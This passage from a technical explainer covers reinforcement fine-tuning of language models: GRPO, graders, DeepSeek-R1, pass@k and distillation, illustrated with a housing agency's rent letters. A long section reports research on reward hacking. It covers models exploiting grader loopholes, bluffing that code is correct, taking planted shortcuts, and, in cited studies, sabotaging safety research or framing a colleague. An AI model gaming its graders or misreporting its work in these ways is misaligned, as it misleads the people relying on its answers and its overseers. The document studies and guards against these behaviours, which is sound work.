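A strict format also affects what the model learns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a looser test, which accepted a correct answer in any box, raised the starting model's scores on every benchmark. Some of the early gains from reinforcement learning therefore come from presenting the answer properly rather than from better mathematics.

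For code, the grader can run the program against unit tests, which check its output on chosen inputs. The tests need checking too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests weren't public and had a model write programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek threw out tests that failed known correct solutions, then chose tests that caught known wrong ones. The agency could check its own grader the same way, using past cases that staff got right and cases that a tenant successfully appealed.

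When no program can check an answer, a second model can score it against a rubric. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a company answering questions about its security policy. The grading model receives the policy, a reference answer and a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with examples of answers at several levels. An answer with minor omissions gets 0.75, and one that invents policy details gets 0. A reward model is another option. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled answers.

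Many tasks use more than one grader. In OpenAI's example, an exact match checks the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), a model scores the explanation, and each counts for half, so a wrong verdict with a good explanation can earn half marks. That would suit rent reductions poorly, because a persuasive letter with the wrong amount is worse than a clumsy one. The agency should multiply the two scores, as OpenAI did with helpfulness and safety for GPT-5, so that a letter with the wrong amount scores zero.

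DeepSeek added a score for the share of words in the target language, which kept the model from mixing languages but slightly lowered its coding results. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's errors, and reward models are especially easy to exploit.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The update needs a standard for what counts as a good score on a given prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm before 2024, gets it from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, that predicts the score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead uses the average score of all the answers sampled for that prompt and saves the memory and compute of the second model. The advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

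$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is its score and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the agency's model reads one tenant's email eight times and gets the rent reduction right twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = 0.433$$

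Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training pushes each right answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model miscounts the household but gets the right amount by chance, training reinforces the miscount too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of the reasoning, but this needs a grader that can judge steps.

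Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. If one answer in eight is right, it has an advantage of +2.65, but if four in eight are right, each has an advantage of +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Some researchers leave out the division, but then hard questions with few right answers count for less, and those may be the most useful.

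The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the group, of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

π_old is the model that wrote the answers, so ρ_i is answer i's current probability divided by its probability when it was written. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a right answer stops influencing the weights once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong one stops once it has become 20% less probable. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula to each token separately, while *DeepSeek-R1* writes it for whole answers.

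Clipping matters when a model is updated several times from one set of answers. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had already changed 15 times. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. A good answer could become 11 times as probable before clipping applied, and clipping never applied to bad answers. DeepSeek warns that a low ε wastes much of the training signal and a high one can make training unstable.

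GRPO can also subtract β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 in R1, where it also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. Many later experiments leave the penalty out.

### Choosing prompts the model can learn from

If all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every score minus the mean is zero. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the differences are again zero. Either way every advantage is zero, so apart from any KL penalty the prompt has no effect on the weights, though the agency has still paid for eight answers. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

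For a model that answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The best prompts are therefore of medium difficulty for the model being trained. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that keep choosing such prompts as training goes on.

Before training, the agency should have the starting model answer each email at least eight times and drop the emails it always gets right. It should read the emails the model always gets wrong, because the caseworker's amount may be wrong or the prompt may lack the rule. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead keeps sampling during training until it has enough groups with both right and wrong answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*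 that this took three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms.

Prompts also get easier as the model improves. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. The share of problems it got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, its accuracy rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on new ones, so stopping then would have saved three quarters of the training.

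### DeepSeek-R1 and its stages

Recipes such as Tülu 3 already included reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but R1 made it central. DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 answers per question. As the model's accuracy on AIME rose, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. The model came to recheck its work more often even though DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

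R1-Zero was hard to read, and DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give scores for each:

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1,444 |
| SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1,534 |
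| Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1,687 |
| SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1,746 |
| Then reinforcement learning with reward models added | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2,029 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but barely changed how well the model followed instructions. The last stage, which added the reward models, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

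For the stage in the fourth row, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and trained it by SFT alone. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning answers that DeepSeek had generated with the third-row model and filtered for correctness. The new model scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for the third-row model. SFT can therefore pass on the ability to produce good answers once reinforcement learning has produced them.

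DeepSeek estimated that R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 in rented chips, excluding pretraining. Their scores are now out of date, but much of the later work adopted their combination of a checkable task, groups of sampled answers and GRPO.

### Running a training job

OpenAI's guide sets out five steps:

1. Write a grader that gives every answer a number.
2. Upload the prompts, with any reference answers the grader needs, and set some aside for validation.
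3. Start the job.
4. Test saved copies of the model during training, and correct the data or the grader if necessary.
5. Put the finished model into use.

OpenAI is closing the service, but the agency could follow the same steps with an open-weight model at a hosting company.

The average score on the training prompts jumps around because each step uses different prompts. The average on the validation prompts is steadier, and OpenAI's service keeps the three copies of the model that score highest on it. But the same grader produces both averages, so a high score may only mean that the model's answers exploit a weakness in the grader. The guide therefore tells customers to read a representative set of answers before they use the model. Before training, the agency should also set the grader to give 0 to any answer that contains no amount, since a grader that crashes on such answers doesn't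 train the model to stop writing them.

### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero seemed to show that reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With n attempts at a problem, c of them right, the estimate is

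$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the email with two right answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 means the model can solve the problem but usually doesn't.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems of the same kind:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
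|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was right nearly three times as often as the starting model on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems with 256 attempts. Five other algorithms gave similar results after the same short training. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

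Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the starting model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in code, where guessing is close to impossible. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its starting model at every k.

Li and Liu give a mathematical reason to expect such a limit when training includes a KL penalty. The best possible model under the penalty is

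$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where R is the reward. With β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for right answers, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most e⁵, or about 148. A model that is right 1% of the time could reach 60%, but one that is right once in a million attempts would still be right only about once in 7,000. At R1's β of 0.001 the penalty allows almost any change, and the practical limit is whether the model ever writes a right answer during training. The penalty didn't protect pass@k either. When Yue and colleagues added one with the same β, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

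But greater reliability alone can make new problems solvable, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, without teaching it any new kind of step, it will solve the problem about one time in eight.

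Chen and colleagues think that falling pass@256 says more about where training spends its effort than about what reinforcement learning can do. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

so more training on it can't raise pass@256, though it can make the model's answers more alike. Most updates go to such problems. When Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number went the other way.

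They then trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO would have provided no training signal on these problems. Their version scored wrong answers −1 and skipped the group normalisation, so it still made wrong answers less likely. Since the model saw no right answers in those updates, the gain may come from more varied attempts rather than from learning how to solve problems.

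Their finished method, which gives most of the weight to problems without a success, raised pass@256 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. GRPO lowered it to 46.7%, a loss of two problems. On three larger benchmarks the method stayed within half a point of the starting model, so it clearly prevents losses, but there is little evidence that it adds ability.

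*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Across five models, its method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, the researchers found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it by SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used GRPO. Even those few solutions may have supplied the new ability, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

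The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may unlock new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This view fits these results better than either extreme. Most of the pass@k experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they don't show what much longer runs on larger models can do.

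For the agency, pass@1 matters far more than pass@256, because it sends one letter and has no way to pick the right amount out of 256 attempts. Losses at high k matter more in programming, where tests can identify a working attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the starting model could solve and the trained model can't, as well as the average score. The agency can find these by running each test email several times before and after training. If the emails that the trained model can no longer answer correctly come mostly from unusual households, such as a tenant with two part-time jobs and a lodger, a better average would hide worse service for those tenants.

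## When the model learns to satisfy the grader instead of the task

Reinforcement fine-tuning raises the grader's score, which is only an estimate of how good an answer is. When the score keeps rising but the answers get no better, the model is reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score J of an answer as

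$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the grader's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and ε is random error. Hacking occurs when training increases the average B while the average r_true stays level or falls.

Suppose the agency's grader searches the whole letter for the correct rent reduction instead of reading it from a fixed field. The model writes eight drafts to one tenant. One correctly gives the reduction as £42.50. Another lists three figures, £30, £42.50 and £55, and the grader accepts that too. The other six are wrong. GRPO gives each of the two accepted drafts an advantage of +1.73, as in the earlier example, so training reinforces the evasive draft as strongly as the correct one. If listing figures is easier than working out the right one, the habit will probably spread. Once all eight drafts pass, every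 advantage is zero and the score does nothing to correct the habit.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study graders that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then

$$\text{share correct} = p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose training raises the share of answers that pass the grader from 50% to 90%, while the share of passing answers that are wrong grows from 20% to 70%. The average score nearly doubles, but the share of answers that pass the grader and are correct falls from 40% to 27%.

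Moya and colleagues prove that the scores and other training records can't, in general, reveal this. If the grader gives the same scores when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong, the model goes through the same updates and leaves the same records. A program that has only those records can't tell the two cases apart. An employee who knows the rent rules can distinguish them by reading the drafts.

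The more often the model makes an error that the grader accepts, the more training reinforces it, so the outcome depends partly on how common these errors are at the start. In a simplified simulation, correctness improved when errors began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and included it in the model's earlier SFT, so the result doesn't show how large the gap between accepted and correct answers usually is.

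### A weak grader and a strong one

Most real graders are less crude than this. For open questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a model check each one. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the grader credits it and 0 if not.

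In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using a grader model to score its answers against rubrics. In each field they trained one copy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

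Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected:

| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
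| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two thirds of what the weak grader counted as new progress in medicine was false. Before training, the grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, so its initial error rate was a poor guide to how large the problem would become. The same problem occurred in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the false share in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

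The panel is an imperfect reference, because its members agreed with human experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. Each set-up also had only one training run. But a separate test on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, supports the result. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept its gain.

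Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some, as when a letter gives the new rent but not the date it starts. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied, such as a letter's unstated reason for a decision. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right subject but did not give the required information, for example by explaining how to complain instead of how to appeal.

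The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly identical. Better graders therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The agency could prevent many errors of the first type by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can't reward or penalise anything the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against its starting model. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it.

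On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent, so adding another paragraph could raise the score a lot with little risk of lowering it.

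Replacing the weak grader with a better one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The instructions for judging without the rubric favoured short, accurate answers over long ones with mistakes, which may partly explain the preference for the starting model. The researchers also didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

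If the agency's rubric listed only a polite opening, the reason for the decision, appeal rights and a phone number, the model could learn to put all four into every letter, even a reply to a tenant who only wants to know when the plumber is coming. The rubric also needs to penalize faults, such as a claim that isn't in the case record or a paragraph that doesn't answer the email.

### Graders that err towards approval

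Some grader errors do more harm than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task whose true score they could calculate exactly. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing whichever of ten facts decided the outcome. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an exact grader and with several faulty ones.

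One faulty grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize extra ones. Its score for the trained model reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The model trained with the faulty grader had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough.

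A grader that made random errors on 15% of the facts did about as much damage, leaving true scores of 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. But the scores it gave were also low, at 0.515 and 0.346, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the grader that rewarded padding gave near-perfect scores.

Another grader checked only the final decision, which the model almost always got right. It soon gave every answer full marks, and because GRPO learns from differences between scores, 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. Graders with one access rule missing did no clear harm. Their scores were too low, but they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The agency can't count on its grader's errors being as harmless, because a grader that uses last month's income limit would reject the right amount and accept the wrong one.

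A developer can look for such faults before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two, counting a tie as half. The grader that allowed padding was wrong 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision was wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. When the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, graders that scored too high still did more damage, but the amount varied widely. If a grader must err in one direction, they recommend erring towards rejection.

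According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the rate at which a grader accepts each kind of wrong answer predicts what a model will exploit much better than the grader's overall accuracy does. The agency should therefore test its grader on likely evasions, such as letters that list several amounts, as well as on ordinary mistakes.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a grader to study how soon a model learns to exploit them. The grader added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to do so sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. With a bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to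 47.4.

### Rewards that teach bluffing

A grader that can check one kind of answer but not another can also teach a model to bluff. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short programs were correct. If a model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a grader can confirm that answer by running the program. It can't confirm "correct" this way, because passing some tests doesn't prove a program has no bugs.

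Suppose the reward is b for "correct", without any check, and r for "buggy" with a working example. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the example works, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the average advantage of a bluff, without dividing by the standard deviation, is

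$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

Training therefore favours bluffing when pr/b is below 1 and honesty when it is above 1. A model that finds a working example 70% of the time will learn to bluff if both answers receive the same reward. For training to favour honesty, the reward for an honest answer would have to be at least 1.43 times the reward for a bluff.

This rule predicted the results well. Across two coding models, several kinds of logic puzzle and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 recovered, because the model got better at finding proof before it stopped making honest attempts. But too high a reward for "buggy" made the coding models worse at recognising correct programs. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well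 as before training.

The internal activations of the models that learned to bluff on the logic puzzles still differed between true and false cases. Given a random true case and a random false one, a probe fitted before training and left unchanged ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Training had changed what the models reported, much as fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in a model that still detects harmful requests.

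The same arithmetic applies to "I don't know". A grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, because a guess might score and an admission of ignorance never does. One remedy is to give 0 for "I don't know" and subtract λ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% likely.

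If the penalty is too large, the model may stop answering even when it could succeed. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model that was right on 70% of mathematics problems. With a penalty of about 9, it almost stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the one run they tried, even though the simple rule gives a limit of 2.3 for a model with that accuracy.

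They also found that the order of training matters. On harder logic puzzles, models trained first with a generous reward for honest attempts remained at least 67% honest after the researchers cut that reward. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering. The agency could begin with a small penalty for wrong rent reductions and increase it as the model improves. It should also check that the model still answers emails containing all the figures it needs.

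### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat at one task may cheat at others, or behave badly in ways unrelated to graders. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such models find new ways to cheat in unfamiliar settings and sometimes misbehave more broadly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reinforcement learning amplifies cheating learned in SFT, and that the cheating carries over to new subjects.

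Those models began by copying examples of cheating. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, a form of emergent misalignment. Later tests on open models gave mixed results.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on coding tasks with planted loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. The worst run averaged 14.8% misaligned answers across six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model could frame a human colleague to get its trading programme expanded. In some set-ups, GPT-OSS-120B cheated with little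 or no increase in other misconduct.

The effect was clearer in Llama-3.3-70B, which Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Without any countermeasure, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on average, while models trained after the researchers closed the loopholes didn't. Harmless cheating can therefore lead to worse conduct, but it doesn't always. Failed attempts to produce the effect are also less likely to be published, so the published results may make it look more common than it is.

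Jose and Stastny also prevented most of the spread with inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such instructions. Training the model beforehand on 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as acceptable led it to speak approvingly of cheating, but its misalignment scores after reinforcement learning were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

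Forbidding cheating isn't enough either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Twelve models took a shortcut in 17% of trials on average. In further tests on five models, cheating generally rose with the difficulty of the game. An explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

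### Catching the problem during training

The most direct remedy is to fix the grader's loopholes, but a developer first has to know they exist. A second grader that never influences training can help reveal them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes having a stronger judge from another model family rate the same answers every 20 steps. A constant bias in that judge would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the training grader's scores rise. A widening gap between the two is therefore a useful warning, but both graders may share a blind spot and miss the same loophole.

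Human audits can supply information that neither grader has. In their digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a random sample of the answers the grader had accepted and used the errors they found to correct each update. Let g be the direction in which the grader's reward would move the weights, and let h be the direction that makes the audited errors more common. The correction removes the part of h that lies along g and moves the weights against the rest:

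$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^{\top}h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing the part along g lets the model keep improving its acceptance rate while correct answers replace accepted errors. Auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter raised it to 95.2%. These audits were always right and all the errors came from one planted shortcut, so an agency with tired staff and many kinds of error should expect a smaller gain.

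Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop training, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric C in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}\right]$$

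The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write the same things without the rubric as it would with it. The method needs no outside judge. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

The benefit was small in the one comparison that measured it. Across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for following the training grader. The gap also can't be used to detect problems the rubric omits, because it compares the model with a version of itself that follows the same rubric. The agency should therefore have employees compare letters from before and after training without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which.

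## Distillation step by step

Distillation trains a student model to behave like a teacher model. The agency's bills are too small to justify distillation as a way to save money, but privacy might justify it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out that an organisation can run a small model on its own computers. If the agency decided that tenants' emails must never leave the building, a large model could teach a small one to answer them, using practice emails with the personal details removed.

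The forms of distillation differ in who writes the training text and in what the teacher has to supply:

| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | The teacher | Text |
| Matching probabilities | Usually the teacher | A probability for every possible next token |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the tokens the student chose, or for every possible token |

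### Training on the teacher's answers

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The agency would give the teacher a few thousand practice emails with the relevant rules, throw out the bad replies and train the student on the rest. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek taught small Qwen and Llama models this way, using R1's written reasoning.

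Any model that returns text can be the teacher, but there may be legal restrictions on using it. Several large providers forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and the licences of open-weight models vary. A letter-writing assistant for one agency may not count as a competitor, but the agency should check the terms before collecting any answers.

Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up its style and confidence without its accuracy. The student can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in the text. Mistakes also accumulate as outputs get longer. If once in every 1,000 tokens the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, about 26% of its 300-token letters and more than 99% of its 5,000-token chains of reasoning will contain at least one such mistake.

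Like the staff's letters, the teacher's answers contain no examples of recovering from such a mistake, which makes another mistake more likely after the first. This arithmetic treats each mistake as independent, so the real figures are probably worse.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton and colleagues introduced knowledge distillation in 2015 to train compact models, according to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In this form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas a written answer shows only the tokens the teacher sampled. If the teacher gives "call" 0.5, "email" 0.3 and "write" 0.2 after "Please", the student can learn all three probabilities from one position. Training on enough sampled answers aims at the same target, but each answer carries less information.

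The agency would need a teacher whose weights it can run, or a service that returns full probabilities. The teacher and student should also divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities can't be compared directly.

Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models, in one direction or the other. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, use both. With π_T for the teacher and π for the student, the forward objective is

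$$\mathcal{L}_{F} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

and the reverse objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The dot stands for every token that could come next. Here the teacher generates the text for forward KL and the student generates it for reverse KL, though developers sometimes use other pairings.

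Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises it for giving a high probability to anything the teacher would rarely write, and charges little for dropping some of the teacher's options. Take a teacher with two good ways to open a letter and two imperfect students:

| Opening | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
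| An apology | 49.5% | 98% | 33.3% |
| A question about access to the flat | 49.5% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Thanks for a rent payment | 1% | 1% | 33.3% |
| Forward KL from the teacher | – | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | – | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Student B scores better under forward KL, although a third of its letters about damp would open by thanking the tenant for the rent. Student A scores better under reverse KL because it rarely writes a bad opening, although it has almost lost one good one. A perfect copy of the teacher would score zero under both, so the direction matters while the student is still some way from the teacher. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* that recent research has questioned how well this textbook contrast holds.

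### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation gives the student practice with its own mistakes:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. Software subtracts the student's log probability for each token from the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive result more probable and tokens with a negative result less probable.
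5. The updated student writes new answers.

The signal for token t is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

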